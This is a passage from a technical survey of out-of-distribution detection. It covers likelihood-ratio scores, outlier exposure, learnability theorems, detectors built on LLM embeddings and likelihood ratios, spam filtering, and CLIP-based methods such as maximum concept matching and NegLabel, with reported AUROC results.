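| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0000015 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.130 | 0.352 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.242 | 55 |

At x = −3, the ID density is very low, so a density detector would flag the input. But the OOD density is about 3,000 times lower, so the input is almost certainly ID. At x = 1.5, the ID density is moderate and a density detector would probably accept the input, although the ratio favors OOD. The density detector also cannot distinguish −3 from 3, because the ID density is the same at both points, even though the ratio favors ID at −3 and OOD at 3.

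When both detectors flag 5% of ID inputs, using low density instead of the ratio reduces the share of OOD inputs caught from 64% to 52%. It also reduces the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86.

The base rate still matters. If 1% of inputs are OOD, an input at x = 1.5 has only a 2.7% chance of being OOD.

The right answer also depends on where the OOD inputs lie. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, the ratio would be exp(−2x − 2), and the answers at −3 and 1.5 would both reverse. If they were equally likely to come from either side, the ratio would rise with distance from 0 in both directions, so low density would be the best test. The ID data are identical in all three cases, so an engineer could not work out which detector to use from ID data alone, however much there was.

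For the same reason, a model that fits the ID data better can be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, the best-fitting model has a mean of 0. A model whose mean is far too low detects OOD inputs better, because it gives a lower density to almost any input further to the right and so ranks inputs nearly as the ratio does. Li and colleagues also tested this on real embeddings. They simplified the covariances of the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance to deliberately worsen its fit to ImageNet, and detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

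### Stand-ins for the unknown distribution

Nobody knows p_out in advance, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Ren and colleagues developed one for identifying bacteria from their DNA. Unfamiliar inputs are common in this field, where an estimated 60% to 80% of sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown.

They trained an autoregressive model on sequences of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of only 0.63. It depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C, a general property of a genome that unrelated bacteria can have in common. Their solution was to cancel out such background properties with a second model:

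1. Train a model on the ID sequences to estimate p_in.
2. Copy the training sequences and change letters at random, typically 10% to 20% of them.
3. Train a second model of the same design on the altered copies, and use it as p_out.
4. Score each new sequence by log p_out(x) − log p_in(x).

The random changes destroy meaningful patterns but leave the overall composition roughly unchanged. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels out and only the meaningful patterns affect the score. AUROC rose to 0.76 for bacteria, and from 0.095 to 0.93 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

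One weakness of the method is that it assumes background and meaning are independent, which is doubtful for photographs, where fish tend to appear in water. Another is that Ren and colleagues chose the rate of random changes using other OOD data, including bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They also trained a classifier to distinguish the original sequences from the altered ones. A perfect classifier would recover the same ratio, but theirs had an AUROC of only 0.64, so even a sound formula can fail if the networks do not learn the right quantities.

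*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) replaces the second model with an ordinary file compressor. The detector compares how many bits the compressor and the density model each use to encode an image. If the density model uses far fewer, it has learned something specific about such images, and the image is probably ID. A flat grey image no longer scores as familiar just because it is simple, since the compressor also stores it in very few bits. Zhang and Wischik show that this comparison is also a likelihood ratio, with a p_out that gives higher probability to images that compress well.

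They interpret classifier scores the same way. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes, gives the same ranking as a likelihood ratio in which p_out(x) is proportional to e^entropy × p_in(x). An engineer who uses entropy as the score in effect assumes that OOD inputs resemble ID inputs but are more often ambiguous. Almost any score can be written in this form, so the form does not justify the score. But it does mean that a detector built only from ID data still relies on an assumption about OOD inputs, even if it is unstated.

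### Training on example outliers

Outlier exposure makes the assumption explicit by supplying examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers on ID data together with a large set of unrelated inputs. The training loss has two parts:

loss = average over ID examples of −log p_y(x) + w × average over outliers of −(1/K) × (log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′))

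The first part is the usual classification loss, where p_y(x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The second part is smallest when the classifier gives all K classes the same probability for an outlier x′. With ten classes, equal probabilities give 2.3, while probabilities of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others give 4.2. The weight w was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training, the detector uses the maximum softmax probability as before.

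The outliers were images from huge web collections for image classifiers and sentences from Wikipedia for text classifiers. The researchers removed images that also appeared in the test sets. AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.98 for CIFAR-10, from 0.65 to 0.92 for a 200-class version of ImageNet, and from 0.62 to 0.89 for a classifier of film reviews. For CIFAR-10, when the detector was set to catch 95% of OOD images, the share of ID images it wrongly flagged as OOD fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

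The method also helped density models, for which the loss penalizes any outlier whose likelihood is not well below that of an ID image. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.16 to 0.76, which was still well below the classifiers' results.

The results depend on the outliers in several ways:

- **Realism.** When the researchers made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorized the noise and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. Artificial images from a generative network were also much less useful than real ones.
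- **Variety.** Using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, 30 outlier classes worked better than ten, but going beyond 50 made little difference. Sheer quantity mattered less, and 50,000 varied images were nearly as good as millions.
- **Closeness to the ID data.** Text outliers worked better after the researchers had processed them to resemble the ID text. Otherwise, the classifier could tell the two apart by superficial cues.

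The outliers did not have to resemble the test inputs closely. For example, a house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. But Zhang and Wischik suspect that real outliers work well largely because they resemble or overlap with the kinds of images in the test sets.

An experiment by Li and colleagues with a related method supports this suspicion. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines and added a third class for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It recognized bottles and cans as OOD but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Hendrycks and colleagues used far more than two outlier classes, so the experiment is better evidence about narrow outlier sets than about broad ones. Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate on altered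 images of its known classes.

### When detection can be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether an algorithm trained only on ID data can be guaranteed to succeed. They fix a set of possible situations, each consisting of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and a base rate, and a set of detectors from which the algorithm can choose. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's average error approaches that of the best available detector as the training sample grows. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every situation in the set.

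If the set contains every possible situation, detection is learnable only in the trivial case where all the available detectors flag the same inputs.

One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could come from either distribution. In the one-dimensional example, the best threshold is x = 1 if half of all inputs are OOD and about x = 3.3 if 1% are. ID training data contain no information about how often OOD inputs occur, so an algorithm could not choose the right threshold even if it knew both distributions exactly.

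Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable across all situations without overlap if three conditions hold:

- The set of detectors has a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way, and it is generally finite for a neural network of fixed size.
- For every input, at least one available detector would flag it.
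- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.

Roughly, a limited set of detectors cannot represent every boundary that might separate ID from OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing a threshold.

Detection is learnable in some cases. For example, a large enough neural network can succeed if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. There are finitely many digital images of a given size, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has about 7,400 digits, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

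Assuming a gap between the distributions is more useful. Detection is learnable if every OOD input is more than some distance τ from every ID input and all inputs lie within a bounded region. The nearest-neighbor score is one method that works under these conditions, which resemble far-OOD detection. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID inputs, and Fang and colleagues leave open when near-OOD inputs can be detected.

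Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which one sample size is enough for every situation in the set. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still reach any desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the situation.

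| Assumptions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | No |

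The second row shows how the relaxation helps. The algorithm draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and accepts only inputs inside a ball. OOD inputs cannot be that close to an ID input, so the detector never accepts them. Its only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the balls cover more of the ID region. If ID inputs can form any number of widely separated clusters, no fixed sample size is always enough, but the algorithm can keep collecting examples until it accepts nearly all new ID inputs.

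The result in the first row is more negative than the earlier theory. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection would be learnable if a set of detectors with finite VC dimension contained a perfect one. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove this with a set whose VC dimension is only 1. They also show that if the only assumption is no overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below π × (1 − π) in every situation, where π is the base rate of outliers. With a base rate of 1%, that limit is 0.99%, just below the 1% error rate of a detector that accepts everything.

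These theorems concern the worst case, and detection may be much easier on real data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real distributions and benchmarks have some of the properties in the table. But the algorithm in the second row needs to be given τ in advance, and no one can tell from ID data how close the nearest OOD input will be. The smoothness result also requires a known limit on how sharply the density can change. The last row requires no such number, but it assumes that the ID region is convex, which means every point between two ID inputs must also be ID. For raw images, if photos of cats and dogs are ID, a pixel-by-pixel blend of a cat and a dog would have to count as ID too.

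A detector therefore needs some assumption about what lies outside the ID data, expressed as a distribution, a set of examples or a minimum distance. Supporters of pre-trained models argue that broad knowledge of the world can provide a better assumption. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reason in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* that unfamiliar text will usually still be human language, so a pre-trained language model should be a more realistic p_out than a uniform distribution over all strings of characters.

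## The view that language models improve the older scores: embeddings and likelihood ratios

Some researchers would keep the score and the threshold and replace only the small model with an LLM. They argue that text detectors are often weak because their networks represent language poorly. An LLM has learned from far more text, so distance scores computed from its embeddings should separate requests that a smaller model confuses, and likelihood ratios from its predictions should be more accurate.

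The approach is also convenient because many companies already run an LLM fine-tuned for their own work, which is most of what such a detector needs. They don't have to collect OOD examples, and some versions don't need class labels either.

### Running the older scores on LLaMA

Most earlier research on text used BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 with a few hundred million parameters at most. They learn by filling in missing words and process the whole sentence at once. An LLM only predicts the next token, so it wasn't obvious that its embeddings would summarize sentences well enough to be used for detecting unfamiliar ones.

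In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested this on Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. They compared two distance scores with two logit scores, and had to adapt all four.

The two distance scores, Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance, use the embedding of the last token because only that embedding can reflect the entire text. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the new embedding and that of the closest stored ID example. For embeddings of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so the cosine distance ranks inputs in the same order as the nearest-neighbor score with k = 1.

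The softmax and energy scores need one logit per class, but an LLM produces one for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues used the logit of the first token in each class name, such as "posi" for "positive". They renamed one of the classes if two names began with the same token.

For far-OOD detection, the ID data were either SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) or 20 Newsgroups (posts to online discussion groups on 20 topics). The OOD data came from unrelated collections, such as factual questions and sentences for translation.

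For near-OOD detection, Liu and colleagues used CLINC150, a 2019 data set of short requests to a dialogue system. It covers 150 intents and includes requests that match none of them. Many researchers treat all 150 intents as ID and the out-of-scope requests as OOD. Liu and colleagues instead took one domain at a time, banking or travel, and treated half its intents as ID and the other half as OOD. For example, a request to transfer money might be ID and a question about an account balance OOD.

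The table gives the AUROC of the smallest and largest models without any fine-tuning.

| ID data | Model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (far-OOD) | 7B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| SST-2 (far-OOD) | 65B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.776 | 0.544 |
| 20 Newsgroups (far-OOD) | 7B | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.441 | 0.571 |
| 20 Newsgroups (far-OOD) | 65B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.508 |
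| Banking (near-OOD) | 7B | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Banking (near-OOD) | 65B | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| Travel (near-OOD) | 7B | 0.895 | 0.887 | 0.584 | 0.637 |
| Travel (near-OOD) | 65B | 0.959 | 0.976 | 0.739 | 0.755 |

Distance scores were almost perfect for far-OOD text at every model size. The logit scores were much worse, sometimes worse than guessing, because an untuned model has not been trained to respond to a newsgroup post with the name of its topic.

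Larger models detected near-OOD text better. On banking, the cosine score's AUROC rose from 0.891 to 0.903, 0.910 and 0.956 as the models grew, and its FPR95 fell from 59% to 20%. Liu and colleagues call the largest model's result a dramatic surge. Most of the AUROC gain came between the 30B and 65B models, but one model is weak evidence for a sudden jump.

Compressing a model can undo some of the benefit. When Liu and colleagues stored LLaMA-7B's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, which reduces the memory it needs, the cosine score on SST-2 fell from 0.990 to 0.960. Using 16 bits made almost no difference.

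### What fine-tuning adds

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to write the name of the correct class after each input, a method they call generative fine-tuning. They trained small matrices added to each layer and left the original parameters unchanged.

Fine-tuning the 7B model raised the cosine score on banking requests from 0.891 to 0.964 and the softmax score from 0.720 to 0.936. The fine-tuned 7B model was slightly better than the untuned 65B model on both banking and travel requests, so a company with labeled examples may not need the larger model.

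A few examples can be enough. With one example per class, the cosine score reached 0.991 for 20 Newsgroups and 0.905 for banking. The Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 0.5, because a single example doesn't show how widely its class spreads.

The usual alternative is discriminative fine-tuning, which replaces the layer that predicts tokens with a new layer that outputs one logit per class. In a comparison on SST-2, all four scores were consistently better with generative fine-tuning, especially the distance scores. Earlier research on RoBERTa found that distance scores worsened as discriminative training continued. A plausible reason is that a classifier is trained only to separate its own classes, so its embeddings can lose information that would distinguish other inputs. Even with generative fine-tuning, long training could still harm the logit scores. SST-2 is an easy test with only two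 classes, so the advantage of generative fine-tuning may not hold for a task with 150 intents.

The gain over older models depends heavily on the task. For 20 Newsgroups, untuned RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B both had a cosine score of 0.998. For SST-2, the score rose from 0.919 with RoBERTa-large to 0.990 with LLaMA-7B. The largest difference was on banking requests after fine-tuning, where LLaMA-7B scored 0.964 and RoBERTa-large scored 0.793.

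When "bank balance" was an in-distribution intent, RoBERTa wrongly accepted most requests about bills, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected these requests but still accepted "what is the balance on my bills", which a person might also misread.

### Are the embeddings evenly spread?

Liu and colleagues explain the success of cosine distance by the shape of the embedding space. If embeddings point evenly in all directions, the space is isotropic. If they crowd into a narrow cone, it is anisotropic, and even unrelated sentences have a high cosine similarity. They measured this by averaging the similarity over all pairs of sentences:

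anisotropy = |average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j|

On CLINC150, the value was 0.9991 for RoBERTa-large and 0.4731 for LLaMA-7B. They concluded that the embeddings of LLMs are isotropic.

LLaMA's embeddings are clearly less crowded, but with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 they are still far from isotropic. Each embedding contains 4,096 numbers. If the directions were random and evenly spread, the cosine similarity of two embeddings would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The measured average is about 30 standard deviations higher. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) makes the same comparison for several kinds of models and finds that their typical similarities would be very unlikely in an isotropic space.

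The explanation has two further problems. First, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector can work even when nearly all similarities are around 0.999, for example if ID inputs score 0.9995 and OOD inputs score 0.9985. RoBERTa's cosine score of 0.998 on 20 Newsgroups suggests that crowding doesn't have to prevent good detection.

Second, the Mahalanobis distance corrects for uneven spread, so if crowding were the main cause, it should have closed most of the gap between the models. On banking requests, it raised RoBERTa's result only from 0.793 to 0.821, while LLaMA reached 0.958. It seems more likely that LLaMA's embeddings contain distinctions between intents that RoBERTa's lack. LLaMA-7B is about 20 times larger than RoBERTa and was trained on different text with a different objective, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

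Crowding can still matter when a few directions dominate. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a small number of "rogue" dimensions account for most of the cosine similarity between any two tokens. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models, using tasks such as recognizing paraphrases. In nine of the models, including the ordinary LLMs Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance, so evenly spread embeddings are not a general property of LLMs.

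The best alternative to cosine similarity improved the rank correlation with human labels by an average of 0.055 for those nine models, but only 0.001 for the other ten. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine similarity's performance recovered and the alternatives lost most of their advantage. None of these tasks was OOD detection, but an engineer could run the same check before choosing a distance score.

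Anisotropy may not be a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that it could reflect a useful reduction in the number of dimensions, which may help large models generalize.

### Distance scores on newer models

Studies of newer models confirm that the choice of embedding matters more than the choice of score. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) combined embeddings from LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3, Mistral and OpenAI models with various anomaly detectors. Deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest-neighbor distance.

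In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in each text, fitted one Gaussian to the unlabeled ID data and scored each text by its Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's center. They compared this method with ReSCOPED, a more complicated detector that trains a small diffusion model to learn the local shape of the ID data.

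| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The difference between the detectors almost disappeared with the 4B model. Its results on CLINC150 were also better than those of the best fine-tuned BERT method in the comparison, which scored 0.821. But on SST, where the OOD text comes from other collections, BERT with the Mahalanobis distance was still the best. As with LLaMA, the larger models helped mainly with requests that resemble the known ones.

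Such a detector can run before a chatbot starts to answer, so the system could decline an out-of-scope request without generating any text. The LLM has to compute embeddings of the request anyway, and Barkley and colleagues found that ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds of delay on one graphics card.

However, a distance score can fail even when the embeddings contain useful information. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) summarized how a text's representation changes from layer to layer in nine numbers, mostly using the 0.6B Qwen3 model. With ordinary tweets as ID and hateful tweets as OOD, a classifier trained on labeled examples of both had an AUROC of 0.644. The distance from the ID data, computed from the same nine numbers, had an AUROC of 0.444, so it tended to rank hateful tweets as more familiar than ordinary ones.

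The center of the hateful tweets was further from the ID data, but they were more tightly clustered, so many ordinary tweets were further out than most hateful ones. When Saghir stretched the hateful group to the same spread as the ordinary one, the AUROC rose to 0.545. The reversal is similar to the one for house numbers and CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar images also varied less than the familiar ones. Distance did rank OOD inputs correctly when they were news stories or encyclopedia entries on other topics.

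### Dividing one likelihood by another

The other way to use an LLM is to estimate the likelihood ratio. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is separate from the OpenOOD benchmark by another team of that name, take the original LLM as a model of text in general and a fine-tuned copy as a model of the ID text:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

The detector works as follows:

1. Engineers fine-tune a copy of the LLM on ID text, which needs no labels.
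2. Both models compute the log-likelihood of each new text, token by token.
3. The detector subtracts the fine-tuned model's log-likelihood from the base model's. A higher result means a less familiar text.

Suppose the ID data are long newsgroup posts, and the detector receives a 300-token post and an unrelated 10-token sentence. Suppose also that fine-tuning raises the likelihood the model assigns to the post and slightly lowers the likelihood it assigns to the sentence.

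| Text | log p_base | log p_tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID post, 300 tokens | −900 | −840 | −60 |
| OOD sentence, 10 tokens | −30 | −32 | +2 |

Both models give the short sentence a much higher likelihood, so a detector that flags low likelihood would flag the familiar post and accept the unfamiliar sentence. The difference ranks them correctly, because it measures how much fine-tuning changed each likelihood.

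Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in real data with Llama 2. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and SST-2 as OOD, plain likelihood from the 7B model had an AUROC of 0.008, while the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. The ratio corrected the failure of plain likelihood on this test, but an older method that measures distances between RoBERTa embeddings also scored 1.000, so the result doesn't show that detection requires an LLM.

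### How much text length explains

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of plain likelihood to length. Each token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so longer texts usually have lower likelihoods whatever their content. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the sentences in SST-2.

Their other results fit this explanation. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.001 for the short requests in CLINC150, but 0.755 for film reviews from IMDB, which are often several paragraphs long. But the data sets also differ in topic and style, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of length. A stronger test would compare ID and OOD texts of the same length.

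Length can also make a detector look better than it is. Saghir tested several scores on text messages, with spam as the OOD data. One score, based on how token embeddings spread out and drift across layers, had an AUROC of 0.919, but its AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared spam only with ordinary messages of similar length. Another score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, so length did not explain all of the detection performance. Matching by length also removed many messages from the test, which may account for part of these drops.

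The ratio does not fully remove the effect of length either. In the invented example, fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the post by 0.2 per token. At that rate, a 10-token ID text would have a difference of −2 instead of −60, much closer to the OOD sentence at +2. Part of the perfect result for 20 Newsgroups may therefore come from the length of the posts. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the ratio also had an AUROC of 1.000 for the long IMDB reviews. But short requests provide less evidence, so they are probably harder to judge.

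### Harder cases for the ratio

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on three sets of requests to dialogue systems. The table compares the ratio with plain likelihood and with a 2021 method that applies the Mahalanobis distance to a smaller model and uses the intent labels.

| Data set | Plain likelihood, Llama 2 7B | Ratio, Llama 2 7B | Mahalanobis with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
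| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio was better than plain likelihood on all three data sets and was the best of the methods that use no labels. But on CLINC150, the smaller model with labels was clearly better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels are more informative there because the data set has 150 intents, compared with 13 in ROSTD and five ID intents in SNIPS. Moving to a 13B model did not help, and the ratio scored 0.915.

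Shaheen and Mendelson (*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, 2026) repeated the test with Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The ratio again scored about 0.998 for 20 Newsgroups against SST-2. On CLINC150, it scored 0.866 with the 2B model and 0.849 with the 9B model. It scored only 0.73 to 0.82 on AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics, when one topic was treated as ID and the others as OOD.

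One likely reason is that fine-tuning on business news makes all news writing more probable, including stories about sport, so a sports story gets a lower score than it should. The best p_out in the likelihood ratio for this task would be the distribution of the other news stories, and a model of human language in general is a poor substitute.

Shaheen and Mendelson's own detector works without fine-tuning the LLM. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's embeddings down into features people can often interpret, such as "terms related to acquisitions". The detector records the ten most active features in each layer. It learns from ID text which features tend to follow those in the previous layer, and it raises the score when the transitions are unusual.

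With the 2B model, this detector scored 0.88 to 0.98 on AG News, well above the likelihood ratio. But it did worse on far-OOD text and reached only 0.739 on CLINC150, which Shaheen and Mendelson attribute to features too coarse to distinguish 150 intents. Some of its errors on AG News were debatable. For example, with business stories as ID, it accepted a technology story about Intel's higher profits and sales.

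### Spam

Spam filtering is a practical test because a company has plenty of ordinary messages but cannot anticipate every kind of spam. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary messages only, then computed the ratio as before. In another version, they fine-tuned a second copy on spam and used it in place of the base model.

| Data set | Plain likelihood | Ratio, no spam examples | Ratio, with spam examples |
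|---|---|---|---|
| LingSpam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

Without spam examples, the likelihood ratio did much better than plain likelihood on LingSpam and Enron, but worse on SMS and slightly worse on SpamAssassin. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last two data sets violate the assumption that unfamiliar text is natural language. Text-message spam contains deliberate misspellings, and SpamAssassin's emails include technical headers. The base model gives such text a low likelihood too, so the ratio may not rise.

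Length may also explain the SMS result. Spam in that collection is usually longer than ordinary messages, which lowers its likelihood. Plain likelihood would then detect spam as OOD because of the same length effect that makes it fail when the ID texts are long.

The version with spam examples was nearly perfect, but those examples mean that spam was no longer an unknown kind of input. A RoBERTa classifier trained on both spam and ordinary messages scored at least 0.997 on every data set, so the larger model offered little advantage when spam examples were available.

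### Questions that a specialized model should not answer

An LLM fine-tuned for one subject may respond badly to questions about other subjects. Zhang and colleagues asked MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics problems, whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. It calculated the percentage of states that have one and gave 30 as its final answer.

This suggests that the answer may reveal an unfamiliar question better than the question itself. Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer each question, then computed four ratios between the base model and the fine-tuned one. They used the likelihood of the question q, the answer a on its own, the two together, and the answer given the question. The last of these follows from two of the others:

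S(a | q) = S(q, a) / S(q)

They also tested models fine-tuned for law and medicine. The table gives the AUROC of 7B models when the OOD questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on general topics.

| Model and ID questions | Question | Answer | Question and answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath, school mathematics | 0.054 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 0.716 |
| MetaMath, competition mathematics | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
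| Law model, legal cases | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Medical model, medical research | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the answer on its own as the most consistent choice, and it avoids the worst failures. But for MetaMath, scoring the answer given the question worked better in every comparison, including those with a 13B model and with two other sets of OOD questions. For the medical model, scoring the question alone worked best on this test.

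They expected the question ratio to be weak because questions are short and uninformative. Its result for school mathematics does not fit that explanation, since an AUROC of 0.054 means the score separated the groups very well but in the wrong direction. This may be because developers often fine-tune such models to predict only the answers, so the models never learn which questions are typical of their subject.

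An engineer with no OOD questions to test on could not tell from these results which ratio to use for a new model. The wrong choice could be much worse than guessing, as it was for the law model, where the ratio that worked best for MetaMath ranked most general questions as more familiar than legal ones.

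## The view that class names can replace training data: image-text models and generated outlier labels

Some researchers think a detector can work without ID data. If a model can compare any picture with any phrase, the class names "cat" and "dog" are enough to define the task, and nobody has to collect photographs or train a classifier.

Replacing training data with class names would save a lot of work. A wildlife project could add a species just by adding its name, while a trained classifier would need new photographs and more training. Names can also describe what lies outside the task. Every detector relies on some assumption about unfamiliar inputs, and with class names people can write that assumption down as a list of words.

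### How CLIP compares pictures with words

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings of the same length. In each training step, CLIP processes a batch of images and captions. The loss is low when each image's embedding is close to its own caption's embedding and far from those of the other captions.

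CLIP can then classify images into categories that nobody trained it to separate:

1. An engineer puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat".
2. The text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding, t₁ to t_K.
3. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, v.
4. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to v.

The similarities fall in a narrow range. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* that an image and a matching text typically have a similarity of about 0.3, and a mismatched pair about 0.1. Engineers therefore often divide the similarities by a small temperature τ, such as 0.01, before applying the softmax function. With τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.02 makes one class about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as another.

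### Maximum concept matching

In 2022, Ming and co-authors proposed using the largest of these probabilities as a detection score, which they called maximum concept matching (MCM):

MCM score = max over k of e^(cos(v, t_k)/τ) / (e^(cos(v, t₁)/τ) + … + e^(cos(v, t_K)/τ))

This is the softmax baseline from 2016 with similarities in place of logits, and a higher score means a more familiar image.

Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and a photo of a fox has a similarity of 0.24 to "cat" and 0.22 to "dog". At a temperature of 0.01, the exponents are 24 and 22, so "cat" gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and the fox looks like a fairly clear cat. A real cat with similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 would get the same score, because the softmax function again discards the overall level.

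MCM still works surprisingly well for a method that uses no ID images. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports results with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and four OOD sets: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. MCM had an average FPR95 of 42.8%, compared with 59.9% for the softmax baseline on a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The energy score on a fine-tuned model did better than both, at 35.9%.

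### Negative labels from a dictionary

If we add the label "fox" to the example, with a similarity of 0.28, the known classes together get (e²⁴ + e²²) / (e²⁴ + e²² + e²⁸), or about 0.02 of the probability, and "fox" gets the other 0.98. The image and the model are the same, but the detector now has a label that matches the image better than "cat" does.

Somebody has to think of "fox", however. NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, avoids this by taking outlier labels in bulk from WordNet, a database of English words:

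1. Collect tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives.
2. Use CLIP's text encoder to measure how far each word is from every ID class name.
3. Rank the words by the 5th percentile of these distances, so that one or two unusual classes cannot rule a word out.
4. Keep the 10,000 words that are furthest away as negative labels.

The score is the share of the probability that goes to all the ID names together:

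NegLabel score = A / (A + B)

Here A is the sum of e^(similarity/τ) over the ID names, and B is the same sum over the negative labels. Summing over the ID names helps with familiar images that could belong to either of two classes. If CLIP gives a photo similar scores for "husky" and "malamute", MCM gives the photo a low score, but NegLabel does not, since both breeds are ID and both count toward A.

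With so many labels, some will match a familiar image by chance. Suppose a cat photo has a similarity of 0.30 to both "cat" and one negative label, and far lower similarities to all the others. Its score would fall to 0.5. NegLabel therefore splits the negative labels into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores. One group then scores 0.5 and the rest score nearly 1, so the average is about 0.995.

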